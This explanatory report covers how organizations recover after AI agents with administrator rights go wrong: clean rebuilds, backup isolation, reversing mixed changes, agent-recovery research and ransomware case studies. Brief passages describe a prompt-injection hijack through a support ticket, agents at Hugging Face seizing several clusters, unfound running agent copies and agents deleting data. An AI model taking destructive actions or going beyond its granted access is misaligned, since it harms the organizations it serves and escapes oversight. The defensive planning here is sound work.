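Servers can be replaced routinely only if the software running on them tolerates it. Kratzke recommends the method only for applications that keep their data in a few separate services and continue working when one of their servers disappears. An old accounting package installed by hand, with its database on the same machine, meets neither condition. Thoughtworks describes a team that doubted it could recreate its live servers, which all differed. The team took several months to move to immutable servers alongside its other work. Small repairs also take longer because even a quick fix requires a full redeployment, according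 to the cloud company Akamai.

Industrial equipment is harder still. A factory cannot replace a furnace's control computer every night, and the manufacturer may support only one tested combination of hardware and software. Some equipment can load its operating system from media that the hardware makes read-only. CSF Tools' *SC-34* lists this among NIST's controls, but none of NIST's standard baselines includes it, not even those for industrial systems. Restarting such a machine removes unauthorized changes to its system files, but known flaws remain until someone physically replaces the media.

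An organization that mostly rents its software has few servers to replace. Its supplier may use immutable servers, but the organization usually cannot check this or order a replacement. It controls its own accounts, permissions, automation rules and connections to other services, and an agent with administrator rights can change all of these. If the supplier allows exports, the organization can at least detect such changes by regularly exporting the settings and comparing them with a reviewed copy.

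All of these organizations can still give their agents disposable workspaces. Each task starts in a new container or virtual machine, built from a signed image and holding only the files and short-lived credentials it needs. When the task ends, the organization keeps the result for review and destroys the workspace. PocketOS's agent would not have found the stray token in such a workspace.

Replacing a workspace does little good if the new one has the same faults. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a survey of internet-facing MCP servers, found that 193 of 464 servers were unreachable three days later. Many were probably temporary, but the same vulnerable code could reappear at a new address. The servers that stayed online tended to be the riskiest.

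A disposable workspace limits what an agent can find and leave behind on its own machine, but it does not undo what the agent does elsewhere, such as deleting a customer database with a credential it was given for the task.

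## Rebuilding from a clean state

After a serious intrusion, an organization may be unable to trust its server images, the service that builds them, or the accounts that control both. Its data may also be wrong or missing. The organization then needs a clean rebuild, because replacing servers is not enough.

The current edition of NIST's guide to recovering from attacks dates from 2016. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), which replaced a separate guide on handling incidents, also covers the decision to start recovering. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes a checklist for ransomware victims that is more specific about the first hours after an attack.

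### A rebuild from start to finish

Suppose an attacker uses instructions hidden in a support ticket to take control of a company's maintenance agent on 3 March. The agent can administer most of the company's servers. Staff notice the takeover on 20 March.

First they declare that they no longer trust anything the agent's credentials could have changed since 3 March, including systems that look healthy. CISA advises isolating affected systems immediately, and taking the network offline at the switches if several parts of it seem affected. Taking the network offline stops much of the business, so somebody needs the authority to order it at night or on a weekend. NIST recommends using predefined criteria to decide when recovery begins. It warns that observing the attacker or investigating more thoroughly can conflict with returning to normal quickly.

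Next, staff set up an isolated environment, such as a new cloud account or a separate network, with new administrator accounts and freshly installed workstations. The environment has no connection to the old systems, and no agent can access it. Data enters through a single route, where staff can inspect it.

The first systems to rebuild there are the ones all the others rely on. The identity system comes first because it controls whose logins the others accept. Staff can restore a copy made before 3 March and compare its administrators with an approved list, or set up a new system and enroll only the people they need at first. Either way, they create new signing keys and passwords. Naming services, which translate a system's name into its network address, also have to be clean, because a false entry could send a clean server's traffic to the intruder's machine. Staff then check the source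 code and server definitions against a copy that the agent had no permission to edit, and build new images.

A circular dependency can block this stage. For example, the password for the backups may be in a secret store whose only intact copy is in those backups. Keeping a few essential credentials and the recovery instructions offline avoids the problem.

Staff then look for the last known-good point, which can differ between programs and data. Programs and settings must date from before 3 March or come from source code that staff have checked. Going back that far for the data too would lose 17 days of orders. If the database is intact, staff can load the records from the 20 March backup onto clean servers. They should load only the records, since a database can also contain small programs that run automatically.

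CISA recommends restoring critical systems first, on a clean network, using a list of critical assets prepared beforehand. The list also has to show what each system depends on. Payments may matter most to the company, but the payment service may not start without the customer database, and neither will accept logins without the identity system.

Before reconnecting anything, staff check that accounts, scheduled jobs and settings match their definitions, that the old credentials fail, and that the original attack no longer works. They also compare the data with records held elsewhere, such as bank statements. They then reconnect services one at a time, never to a system still on the untrusted list. They should reconnect agents last, because suspicious activity is easier to spot without thousands of automated changes.

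NIST divides a recovery into initiation, execution and termination. Unless an organization sets criteria in advance for declaring the recovery finished, emergency accounts and temporary exceptions tend to stay in place.

### Estimating how long it takes

A company can estimate the length of a clean rebuild before it needs one:

**recovery time = decision + preparation + longest chain of dependent systems + data volume ÷ throughput + validation**

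The table works this out for the company above. The data volume and the other inputs are invented.

| Part | What happens | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Staff establish what they no longer trust, and managers agree to shut it down | 4 |
| Preparation | Staff set up the isolated network, clean workstations and access to backups | 10 |
| Longest chain | Identity system (8), keys and naming (4), code and images (4), database software (3), payment service (2) | 21 |
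| Copying data | 200 terabytes at 2 gigabytes a second | 28 |
| Validation | Staff check settings, accounts and records | 12 |
| **Total** | | **75** |

Only the longest chain counts, because an organization with enough staff can rebuild unrelated systems at the same time. Some copying may also overlap with the rebuilding. If all of it did, the total would fall to 54 hours, but a planner should not rely on this because a database usually has to be running before anyone can load data into it.

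Restoring the most urgent data first can shorten a rebuild more than faster equipment. Doubling the throughput would save 14 hours, while restoring only the 20 terabytes that the payment service needs, and leaving the rest for later, would save 25. The only extra work is identifying that data beforehand.

The slowest step limits the speed of the copy. That step may be reading the backup, decrypting it, scanning it for malware or sending it over the network. If scanning runs at half a gigabyte a second, the copy takes 111 hours, or more than four and a half days. If validation then shows that the chosen backup already contains the intruder's changes, staff have to copy and check an older one, which adds another 40 hours.

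In Databarracks' *Data Health Check 2026* (2026), a survey of 500 UK IT professionals, 48% gave a recovery time objective of under four hours. That may be realistic when one server fails and another takes over. A clean rebuild seems unlikely to meet it, because the decision to rebuild may itself take that long.

### Keeping backups out of an agent's reach

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 88% of businesses keep a backup. Whether that backup would survive an agent or intruder with administrator access is less certain and depends on three protections.

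The first is copies that nobody can alter. Many storage services can lock a copy so that even an administrator can't change or delete it before a set date. The lock has to last longer than damage is likely to go unnoticed. If the company above keeps locked copies for 14 days, its oldest copy on 20 March is from 6 March, three days after the attacker took over. An agent that can edit the backup schedule can still stop new copies from being made, so staff need an alert when an expected copy fails to appear. If the copies are encrypted, an agent can also make them useless by deleting the key, even while they are locked.

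Backups also need separate accounts with their own administrators and login. If the backup administrators log in through the company's main identity system or can reset their passwords through company e-mail, an intruder who controls either one can log in as one of them. PocketOS did not separate its backups from its data, and one request deleted both.

Third, no agent should hold, or be able to find, a credential that can change or delete backups. The safest arrangement is for the backup system to fetch data from the live systems, which then need no credential for the backup store. If the live systems must send the data, their credential should let them add new copies but not change old ones. Even permission to read backups is broad, because a backup may contain every customer record the company has. An agent that monitors backups can work from a daily report of their size and age instead.

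NIST rates creating, protecting and testing backups as a high priority for incident response, and identity and access controls as a medium priority. The access rating seems too low for agents, because backups protect data from deletion but are a poor remedy for many small errors.

### When wrong changes are mixed with good ones

An agent's mistakes can look like ordinary work, whereas a ransomware attack is usually obvious and leaves most of the data it encrypts plainly unusable. If an agent updates 200 supplier records a day, 3% of its updates are wrong, and nobody notices for three weeks, it will have made 4,200 changes, of which 126 are wrong. Restoring the database from before the first error would remove all 126, but it would also discard 4,074 correct updates and every change other people and programs made in those three weeks.

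A better approach is to restore the old copy next to the live database and compare the two. If the agent had its own identity, the logs show which differences came from it. If it shared a service account with other programs, staff may have to examine all of their changes too. Staff then check the agent's changes against independent evidence, such as suppliers' letters, and correct only the wrong ones. At five minutes each, checking 4,200 changes would take 350 hours, so they would want to look for a pattern first, such as all the errors involving invoices in one language.

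After finding the wrong records, the organization also needs to check whether people or programs have acted on them. If the agent entered the wrong bank account for a supplier on 5 March, every later payment to that supplier needs attention too. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* suggests combining the dependencies a system declares with the data each step actually read, and checking more widely where the effects are uncertain.

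There are three ways to reverse a change, which *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for checking and repairing AI-generated workflows, distinguishes:

- **Exact undo** applies the opposite change, such as putting back an old address. It is safe only if nobody has changed the record since. If the agent changed a price from €10 to €12 and an employee then corrected it to €11, putting back €10 destroys the correction.
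- **Restoring a checkpoint** returns a whole system to a saved state. It does not reverse anything that happened outside that system.
- **Compensation** takes a new action to offset the old one, such as refunding a payment. The original payment remains in the records, and the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee because of it.

Database researchers developed compensation for long-running transactions well before AI agents existed. Each transaction is divided into steps, and each step has a compensating step to undo it. If a trip needs a flight, a hotel and a car, and no car is available, the program cancels the hotel and then the flight.

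Some actions, such as disclosing a record or sending an e-mail, cannot really be undone. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying such actions before switching on a new version of an agent, and placing stricter controls on them. This seems sensible for any agent. An organization can list an agent's tools, write down how it would reverse the effects of each one, and require approval for those whose effects it doesn't know how to reverse.

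### Who should be able to request an undo

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues propose shared "rollback infrastructure", which would include the means to reverse an agent's actions and a way for people to request a reversal. Banks already cancel fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. Similar arrangements elsewhere would help people affected by someone else's agent. If another person's assistant removed a customer from a gym's waiting list, for example, the customer would have somewhere to ask for the place back.

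Businesses might resist because an online shop finds it harder to predict demand if customers can reverse orders at any time, and somebody has to pay for reviewing the requests. Chan and colleagues also warn of moral hazard, since developers and users have less reason to supervise their agents if others will clean up after them. They suggest insurance premiums or deductibles. The same problem can arise inside a company if its IT department repairs every mistake for free. Charging the department that runs the agent for the repair would be a simple deductible.

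### Experiments with agents that recover from failures

Few systems can do any of this yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

Agents are often bad at recovering from partial failures on their own. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications that agents operate by writing code. They looked for cases where code failed after some of its changes had taken effect. The agent then typically rewrote the code and tried again. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, what the agent did next caused harm that remained at the end of the run. Adjusted for sampling, the rate is 24.6%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 34%.

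In two thirds of the harmful recoveries, the agent repeated something already done. In others, it emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the run or ordered the wrong product. Many of the runs used old models, and nearly all of the confirmed cases involved a simulated shop, so the rate for current agents in company systems could be quite different. But the failures arose from the agents' own code, whereas most other experiments inject faults.

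A common way to prevent repeated operations is to give each one an identifier, so that the receiving system ignores a second request with the same identifier. In a pilot with 17 cases, this did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the repeated operation a new identifier. Trofimov and Novikov also examined identifying operations by their content. This would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but in 30 cases it would also have matched changes that the task required. For example, a second order for the same product may be a mistake or what the customer wants.

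Another approach is to have software handle recovery instead of the model. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally works backwards through the log, running the compensating action for each completed call. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. The software succeeded in two of three runs, while an ordinary agent failed all three, even with instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the one in the main test, every method failed all three runs.

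Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but a more worrying weakness in the design is that the software assumes a tool has no side effects if it finds no compensating action for it. That assumption is wrong for a tool that sends e-mail. An organization using such software should require every tool to have either a compensating action or a label marking it irreversible.

*Atomix* (2026) describes a layer that groups an agent's calls into transactions. The paper counts a task as successful only if no leftover or duplicate effects remain. On simulated retail tasks with a 30% fault rate, 57% of tasks succeeded with the layer, compared with 0% to 7% with six of the seven alternatives. Even with the layer, 43% of tasks failed or left unwanted effects behind.

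All these methods depend on knowing which actions took effect, and an error message doesn't prove that an action failed. A payment can go through even if its confirmation is lost. *Agent libOS* (2026) therefore blocks automatic retries when the outcome is unknown, until there is enough evidence of what happened. For serious failures, the evidence from AppWorld supports the stricter rule of suspending the agent's permission to make changes until someone has established what it already did.

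#### The agent's own state

An agent that has read faulty data may still act on it after the data is corrected. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) tested two repairs on Biomni, an agent for biomedical research, after it had read a faulty file and prepared an action. Replacing only the file left the agent's history, calculations and pending action in place. A separate check rejected the resulting action in all 96 cases with faulty inputs because the agent had relied on the outdated file, and in 39 of those cases the action also differed from the correct decision. When the researchers instead returned the agent to its state before it read the file, all its actions passed the check.

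*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes tracing what the agent derived from a faulty memory and repeating only that work, rather than doing a full reset. *MemTX* (2026) takes a similar approach and records any irreversible action, such as a completed refund, for people to handle. But it can repair only what the agent's records connect to the faulty memory, so if the agent used a false belief without recording that it did, the consequences remain. For an agent with broad permissions, returning to a saved state from before the error is probably safer, even if some good memories are lost.

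### What different recovery tests prove

A discussion exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined incident, can reveal that nobody knows who may shut down the network, but it cannot show that a backup works. Restoring a single file shows that staff can reach the backup and that this file is readable, but gives almost no information about speed. Restoring a full service with its data shows whether the parts work together and how fast data can be restored. For example, if a test copies 2 terabytes in 20 minutes, 200 terabytes would take about 33 hours at the same speed.

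Even in a full service restore, the people running it usually log in through the main identity system, fetch passwords from the usual secret store and find servers through the usual naming service, so the restore may succeed only because those systems still work. The most demanding of the four tests is a rebuild that assumes all three are lost. Only this test would reveal a circular dependency among them.

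Figures on how many organizations run each test are patchy, and most come from companies that sell recovery products. Keepit's *Annual Data Report 2026* (2026) draws on what the backup company's own customers did. A Quest Software survey of 650 IT professionals found that 24% test identity recovery every six months and another 44% once a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Only 24% Of organizations Test Identity Recovery Every Six Months*. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* doesn't come from a vendor, but it covers only whether organizations test their incident response in some way. None of the figures in the table matches its test exactly.

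| Test | What success shows | What remains unknown | Closest available figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | People know their roles and who decides | Whether any technical step works | UK government: 50% of businesses with incident management processes test them |
| Single-file restore | Staff can reach the backup, and one file is intact | Speed, and whether whole systems work | Keepit: 90% of restores are single files, a share of restores and not of organizations |
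| Full service restore | A service and its data work together, at a measured speed | Whether it works without the usual identity system | Databarracks: 51% tested recovery from backups within a year, and 35% recovery from cyber attacks |
| Rebuild with the main identity system lost | The organization can start again from almost nothing | Whether it can do so under attack, and whether the data is right | Infosecurity Magazine: 68% test identity recovery at least yearly, and 24% never do |

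The last figure probably overstates how many organizations could manage such a rebuild, since a company can test its identity recovery plan without rebuilding anything else. Keepit's records also show much less testing, with customers testing identity systems a quarter as often as office applications. In the Databarracks survey, 56% said they had tested their ability to operate after losing all IT, but Databarracks cautions that organizations probably define such a test differently. Some may have practiced taking orders on paper, which is useful but doesn't test whether they can rebuild their systems.

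Whether a company has tested its recovery depends heavily on its size. Keepit reports that nine in ten of its enterprise customers have validated bulk recovery. Channel Insider's *Keepit* reports that among small and medium-sized businesses, about 78% ran no bulk restore in 2025 and 72% restored nothing. Some of them may have tested in other ways, but a small company that gives an agent administrator access may well never have checked that it could recover.

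A recovery test is better evidence of readiness than confidence is. Only 43% of the organizations that told Databarracks they were very confident of handling ransomware had tested recovery from a cyber attack within the past year. Among all respondents, 27% exceeded their recovery time objective in their latest test or real incident.

None of these tests covers an agent's wrong changes scattered among good ones. An organization could test this by planting 100 errors among several thousand correct changes in a copy of its database, then asking staff to repair it. The score should include how much valid work survives, as *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) recommends for automated repairs. A team that fixes 95 of the errors but overwrites 600 correct records may leave the database worse than before.

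## How long recovery takes: evidence from ransomware cases

A clean rebuild estimated at 75 hours can take much longer in practice. The best evidence comes from ransomware victims, who have had to recover in the same way an organization would after someone hijacked an agent with administrator access. Ransomware gangs usually gain administrator rights before they encrypt anything, so the victim has to rebuild without knowing what else the gang changed. Thousands of organizations have had to do this, and several public bodies have published detailed reviews. There is much less evidence from incidents involving agents, and the rebuild at Hugging Face has no published duration.

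### Maersk: ten days or five weeks

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through Maersk, a shipping company with ports and offices in more than 120 countries. NotPetya was a variant of a ransomware program, but it destroyed systems instead of holding them for payment. The following January, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Snabe said the work would normally take at least six months, CIO Dive reported.

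Maersk's full recovery took longer than those ten days. Deloitte, the consultancy that helped Maersk, sent more than 130 people, who worked around the clock. Deloitte says the joint team restarted Maersk's most automated port terminal in nine days and checked the security of more than 1,200 new servers in ten, but took five weeks to rebuild the core IT, including more than 60,000 laptops. Both accounts may be right if Snabe was counting only the first wave of installations. Neither is independent, since Snabe was Maersk's chairman and Deloitte was describing its own work.

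Maersk also had to recover its identity system. Business Knowledge's *Maersk's NotPetya Meltdown*, a secondary account, attributes a key breakthrough to a domain controller in Ghana that the malware had not infected. A domain controller is a server that stores a Windows network's accounts and checks logins. Maersk seems to have had this clean copy of its account data by luck. Another company could get the same benefit by keeping a copy offline.

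Business Knowledge puts Maersk's losses at $250 million to $300 million. According to Snabe, shipping volume fell by only 20% while the company worked largely without IT, because staff kept cargo moving by hand.

### Ireland's health service: 130 days with the attackers' own key

On 14 May 2021, attackers set off ransomware inside Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services. The HSE had about 70,000 devices at 4,000 locations on a network with few internal barriers. It switched off all its systems, including uninfected ones, and many doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper.

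*Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a report the HSE's board commissioned from the consultancy PwC, gives an unusually detailed record of the recovery. After one month, staff had decrypted 47% of servers and restored about half of the applications. After two months, they had decrypted 94% of servers. By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, they had recovered every server and 1,075 of 1,087 applications.

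On 20 May the attackers posted a link to a working decryption key, although the HSE had refused to pay. Until then, staff had been restoring systems from backups, but the attackers had encrypted some of the online backups, and the HSE copied data to tape only periodically. PwC concludes that, without the key, the HSE would very likely have lost data and taken considerably longer to recover.

Much of the delay came from missing information. The HSE had no complete list of its applications, so staff had to find out during the crisis who owned each one, which servers it ran on and sometimes what it was for. They also had no offline network diagrams and no agreed order of recovery. A few people knew how the important systems worked, and everyone else had to wait for them.

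A restored service could still be missing data. The HSE got its e-mail service running again, but some users found their mailboxes empty. The national service desk received more than 38,000 requests for help with e-mail after the attack, over half of them after 20 July.

Reconnection also took time, and the last hospitals finished on 10 September. According to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, each hospital with signs of the attackers had to run its internal systems first without the internet, then with limited internet access, and finally as normal. These checks were slow but necessary, because staff had reconnected at least one possibly compromised system before anyone confirmed that it was clean.

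In 2021, the HSE spent €37 million on running costs and €14 million on equipment and other capital items because of the attack. Those figures leave out staff time and the costs of independently run hospitals. The HSE estimated that the security improvements PwC recommended would cost almost €657 million over seven years, but much of that would pay for work it should have done anyway.

### The British Library: safe data with nowhere to restore it

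The British Library had good copies of its digital collections when ransomware struck on 28 October 2023. But the attackers had destroyed servers, so the library had nowhere to restore the copies. *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024), the library's report, identifies this destruction as the most damaging part of the attack.

New servers solved only part of the problem. Some of the Library's most important software could not run on a secure modern server, or was so old that its supplier no longer supported it. The Library had to modify, replace or rebuild these systems, and it considers them the main reason recovery took so long. A test that restored a single file from backup would have succeeded without revealing this problem.

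British Library staff did not confirm until December 2023 that they had usable backups. A searchable version of the main catalog returned on 15 January 2024, 79 days after the attack, but when the Library published its review in March, readers could reach only about half of the physical collection by volume. The Library planned to rebuild its systems in 18 months. In February 2026, more than two years after the attack, its *Cyber-attack recovery update* still described the restoration of services as under way.

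E-mail, finance and payroll continued almost normally throughout because they ran on outside cloud services. The delay could have been even longer if the Library had not bought some of its replacement equipment before the attack for a planned upgrade.

Databarracks' *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026) puts the cost to the Library at more than ten times the ransom demand. As with the HSE, the cost of recovery is hard to separate from the cost of overdue improvements, because the Library brought forward spending it had already planned.

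### Saint Paul's in-person password reset

On 25 July 2025, monitoring tools in Saint Paul, Minnesota, detected suspicious activity by accounts tied to a critical backup server. According to the City of Saint Paul's *Cyber Incident Report* (2026), staff immediately disabled the accounts and isolated the affected servers, but this did not stop the attacker. The city cut off remote access for most employees by 27 July and shut down the wider network on 28 July.

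In mid-August the city had its employees reset their passwords in person. More than 3,000 came over three days and also had their devices checked, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city set up 80 laptops in an auditorium and brought in a new group every half hour, according to FOX 9's *Hackers post stolen St. Paul data online*.

City officials said security experts had recommended a physical reset as the safest option. An attacker who controls an employee's e-mail account would receive any reset link sent there, while staff handling resets in an auditorium can check who is asking.

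An organization can calculate in advance whether it owns enough clean laptops. Eighty laptops and half-hour slots allow 160 resets an hour, so 3,500 employees need about 22 hours. With 20 laptops, the same job would take almost 88 hours, or eleven eight-hour days.

An agent's credentials are better suited to automatic replacement than employees' passwords, which staff may have to reset in person. But the people who approve an agent's actions and administer its identity system still need new passwords after a serious intrusion. An attacker who keeps control of one of their accounts may be able to grant a rebuilt agent any permissions they like.

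The city's emergency phone line stayed in service throughout. Public internet access in city buildings returned by 18 September, 55 days after the attack, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Paul public internet returns, marking milestone in cyberattack response* (2025). By 22 October, 89 days after the attack, the city had restored 75% of its systems, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout* (2025). Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026) put the cost of the immediate response at $2.5 million. FOX 9's *St. Paul cyberattack* reported $1.2 million in state disaster aid.

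### The cases compared

Nevada's state government recovered faster, although it found its intruder much later. An employee downloaded malicious software as early as May 2025, and the state discovered the attack in August. Full restoration took nearly a month and cost at least $1.5 million, according to AP's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*, which draws on the state's after-action report. Nevada did not pay the attackers. For a time, residents could not get driver's licenses and employers could not run background checks.

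| Case | First important service back | Near-full service | Cost | What slowed recovery | What sped it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | 9 days: an automated port terminal | About 5 weeks for core IT | $250–300 million in losses | Destruction of its Windows systems worldwide | A surviving domain controller; large teams working around the clock |
| Ireland's HSE, 2021 | Identity system within days; about half of applications after a month | 130 days: 99% of applications | €51 million in 2021, excluding staff time | No full list of applications; old systems; incomplete backups | The attackers' decryption key |
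| British Library, 2023 | 79 days: searchable catalog | Still incomplete after more than two years | More than ten times the ransom demand | Destroyed servers; software that could not run on new ones | Safe copies of the data; equipment bought before the attack |
| Nevada, 2025 | Unclear, but the state paid its employees on time | Nearly a month | At least $1.5 million | Unclear | Unclear |
| Saint Paul, 2025 | 55 days: public internet (emergency line never stopped) | 75% of systems after 89 days | $2.5 million for the immediate response | Probably the shutdown of the whole network | Same-day detection; offline backups |

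These times are only roughly comparable because the HSE counted applications, Saint Paul counted systems and Nevada counted services. Commercial victims may care most about restoring a single activity. After attacks in 2025, Marks and Spencer kept its shops open but suspended online orders for weeks, and Jaguar Land Rover stopped making cars for weeks. Either company could have resumed online sales or production while many of its other systems were still down.

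The costs are even harder to compare. Maersk's figure is mostly lost business, whereas those for Nevada and Saint Paul cover only the response. None of the public bodies estimated the cost to residents, patients or readers.

### What a survey of 2,158 victims adds

Organizations tend to publish long reviews of their worst incidents, so these cases probably make recovery look slower than it usually is. Surveys cover more ordinary attacks. One of the most recent is *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) by Sophos, which sells security products. A research firm questioned 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries for the report between January and March 2026. All worked for organizations with 100 to 5,000 employees that ransomware had hit within the previous year.

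Of these victims, 55% said they had fully recovered within a week, including 16% within a day. Another 27% took up to a month, 14% took one to three months, and 3% took three to six months. The median cost of recovery, excluding any ransom, was $375,000. The mean was much higher, at $1.7 million, because a minority of attacks were very expensive.

The recovery times include attacks that failed. In 44% of cases the attackers encrypted nothing, usually because the victim stopped them first. If all of those organizations recovered within a week, only about 20% of the organizations with encrypted data did. The true share could be much higher, but we can't calculate it from the published figures.

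The same problem affects the trend in recovery times. Sophos' 2025 edition found that victims recovered much faster than the year before, but the share of attacks that encrypted data had also fallen sharply, as SC Media's *Ransomware report* noted. The last row of the table below is calculated from the two rows above it and assumes that every victim without encrypted data recovered within a week.

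| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that encrypted data | 70% | 50% | 56% |
| All victims that recovered within a week | 35% | 53% | 55% |
| Lowest possible share among victims with encrypted data | 7% | 6% | 20% |

The jump from 35% to 53% could therefore have happened because more victims had nothing to rebuild, even if no one got better at rebuilding. The rise in the last row is weak evidence of a real improvement in 2026, because a minimum can rise even if the true share doesn't.

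The survey also probably misses some of the slowest recoveries. An organization attacked in December 2025 could not have reported a four-month recovery in January 2026. The longest category Sophos reports ends at six months, so a recovery as long as the British Library's would not fit in any of them. The size limit also excludes organizations as large as the HSE and Maersk.

In this edition, Sophos reports that 66% of victims with encrypted data used backups to recover it and 48% paid a ransom. Since those add up to 114%, at least 14% did both. Some of them may have paid because their backups were incomplete or too slow, as the HSE's were, and others to stop criminals from publishing stolen data. Sophos gives no figure for how often attackers damaged the backups.

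Independent figures on this scale are hard to find. Ireland's state auditor compared the HSE's 130 days with an average of 70 days to contain a data breach, including the time to restore service. That average came from a study of 550 organizations by IBM, which sells security services. In the Sophos survey, recovery took three weeks on average. Much of the difference between the two averages probably comes from what each company counted, since IBM looked only at breaches of personal data and Sophos included attacks that its respondents had stopped.

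The auditor's and PwC's accounts of the HSE are more reliable than either survey, but they cover one very large organization with old systems. A company with 300 employees should expect to need less than 130 days, but it should not assume a week is enough unless it has tested a full rebuild.

### Whether prepared organizations recover faster

Preparation probably shortens recovery, but this is hard to show. Well-prepared organizations stop more attacks early, so they may appear in a survey to have recovered quickly even though they never had to rebuild. They also tend to have more money and newer systems, which would help them recover even without a plan.

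Organizations are not reliable judges of their own recovery either. In a presentation on 27 August 2025, the City of Saint Paul (2025) told Minnesota legislators that it had been able to "detect, contain, and recover quickly." Almost two months later, a quarter of its systems were still down. If the city had answered a survey in August, it might have reported a fast recovery.

Early detection and good backups evidently don't guarantee a quick return to normal. Saint Paul had offline backups, monitoring on its computers and an extra login check for remote access, and it detected its intruder on 25 July and acted the same day. Nevada took about three months to notice its intruder, yet it reported full restoration in nearly a month. The difference may come from how much damage each attacker did, how cautious each government was or what each counted as restored.

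Comparisons within a single incident are more useful because the attacker and the date are the same. The HSE had written recovery plans only for its main identity system. It recovered that system within days, while applications took weeks or months. This is the best evidence in these cases for planning a rebuild in advance. It isn't conclusive, because the HSE would have given the identity system priority with or without a plan, and one system is easier to recover than a thousand applications.

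The same attackers also tried to get into Ireland's Department of Health and Beaumont Hospital in Dublin, both of which are connected to the HSE. Both noticed the attackers and stopped them before they could encrypt much. The Department received a warning on 13 May, called in outside specialists and installed a new security tool that day. The attackers launched the ransomware the next day, but the tool blocked it on most of the Department's systems, including its critical servers.

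The HSE had received similar warnings. On 7 May, a week before the attack, its antivirus software found that six servers contained a tool popular with ransomware gangs. Beaumont alerted the HSE on 12 May, but HSE staff wrongly concluded that the hospital was the source of the threat. PwC believes the HSE could probably have prevented most of the encryption if it had reacted as the other two did.

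That comparison is evidence for fast detection and an early call for help, not for any of the four preconditions. Although the Department had blocked most of the attack, it did not restore e-mail until 20 May and was not reconnected to the government's shared services until 14 June, a month after the attack.

When ransomware hit the British Library, its cloud services kept working, but the servers in its buildings did not. Newer security software protected its laptops and desktop computers from encryption, while older software failed to protect the servers. The Library also had safe copies of its collections but could not use them for months, because it could not recreate the systems that used the data. This delay is the part of the case most relevant to agents, because it is easy to confuse the ability to recover data with the ability to recreate systems.

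An organization that restarts quickly can wrongly believe its network is clean, as one Irish hospital did. While the HSE told everyone to keep systems off and wait, the hospital hired an outside firm to check its network. The firm found it unaffected, and the hospital was able to provide urgent radiotherapy within the first week. But PwC also lists the hospital among those where investigators found encrypted files. Restarting early may well have been right anyway, because patients needed the treatment.

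These cases are much stronger evidence for particular preparations than for preparedness in general. The HSE lost weeks because it had no list of applications and what they depended on. Maersk needed a surviving copy of its accounts, and the British Library needed servers and software on which its data could run. An organization can check that it has each of these before it gives an agent broad permissions.

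### How far the evidence applies to agents

Ransomware cases probably overstate how long an organization would take to recover from a mistake by its own agent. The organization can stop the agent and revoke its credentials without hunting for an intruder, and it should have a record of what the agent did. The HSE, by contrast, had to investigate with almost no central logs, and the attackers had encrypted the server that collected its antivirus alerts. Nobody had mapped which systems its administrators could reach, either. A company that knows its agent could change only 12 servers can leave the other 500 running while it checks those 12.

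Those advantages are easy to lose because they depend on logs that the agent could not edit and on being able to find every running copy of the agent, which OpenAI failed to do at first in July 2026. If the agent also shared its account with other programs, the owner is in nearly the same position as the HSE.

If an attacker has hijacked the agent, the ransomware evidence applies almost directly, and the victim may have less time to react. The HSE's attackers infected a workstation on 18 March and took 50 days to compromise their first server, whereas someone who hijacks a maintenance agent starts with access to the servers. If an agent can administer most of an organization's systems, it is safer to plan for a recovery that takes weeks than one that takes hours.

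Some of the responses that worked would also be less effective against a faster attacker. The Department of Health had about a day between its first warning and the attack. Saint Paul disabled the accounts it knew about on the first day but did not shut down its network until the fourth. The agents at Hugging Face took control of several clusters in less than 13 hours. Against an intruder that fast, Saint Paul would have needed to shut down its network on the first night.

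A faulty agent can also do damage that no decryption key will reverse, such as deleting a database. Ransomware gangs usually want victims to be able to recover their data, because otherwise nobody would pay. The HSE was able to decrypt data without paying, and 48% of the victims with encrypted data in the Sophos survey got data back by paying. The closest comparisons to a deleted database are therefore Maersk and the British Library, which had to find surviving copies and build new systems around them.

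Separate systems limited the damage at several of these organizations. The British Library could still pay its staff because its payroll ran elsewhere, and Ireland's COVID-19 vaccination system escaped because the HSE had built it outside the main network. An agent with broad permissions may have credentials for both the main network and the systems kept separate from it. If one agent manages both a company's own servers and its cloud services, whoever hijacks it can damage both, and the company loses the systems it was relying on to keep operating.

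Ransomware is also easy to notice. Hospitals reported encrypted systems to the HSE less than two hours after the attack began, so the HSE knew when to start recovering. An agent's wrong entries may go unnoticed, and they remain after the systems are running again. The HSE had a similar problem with its records after it restored its systems. Staff had to enter weeks of paper notes and check that the records were complete, and some information was permanently lost.

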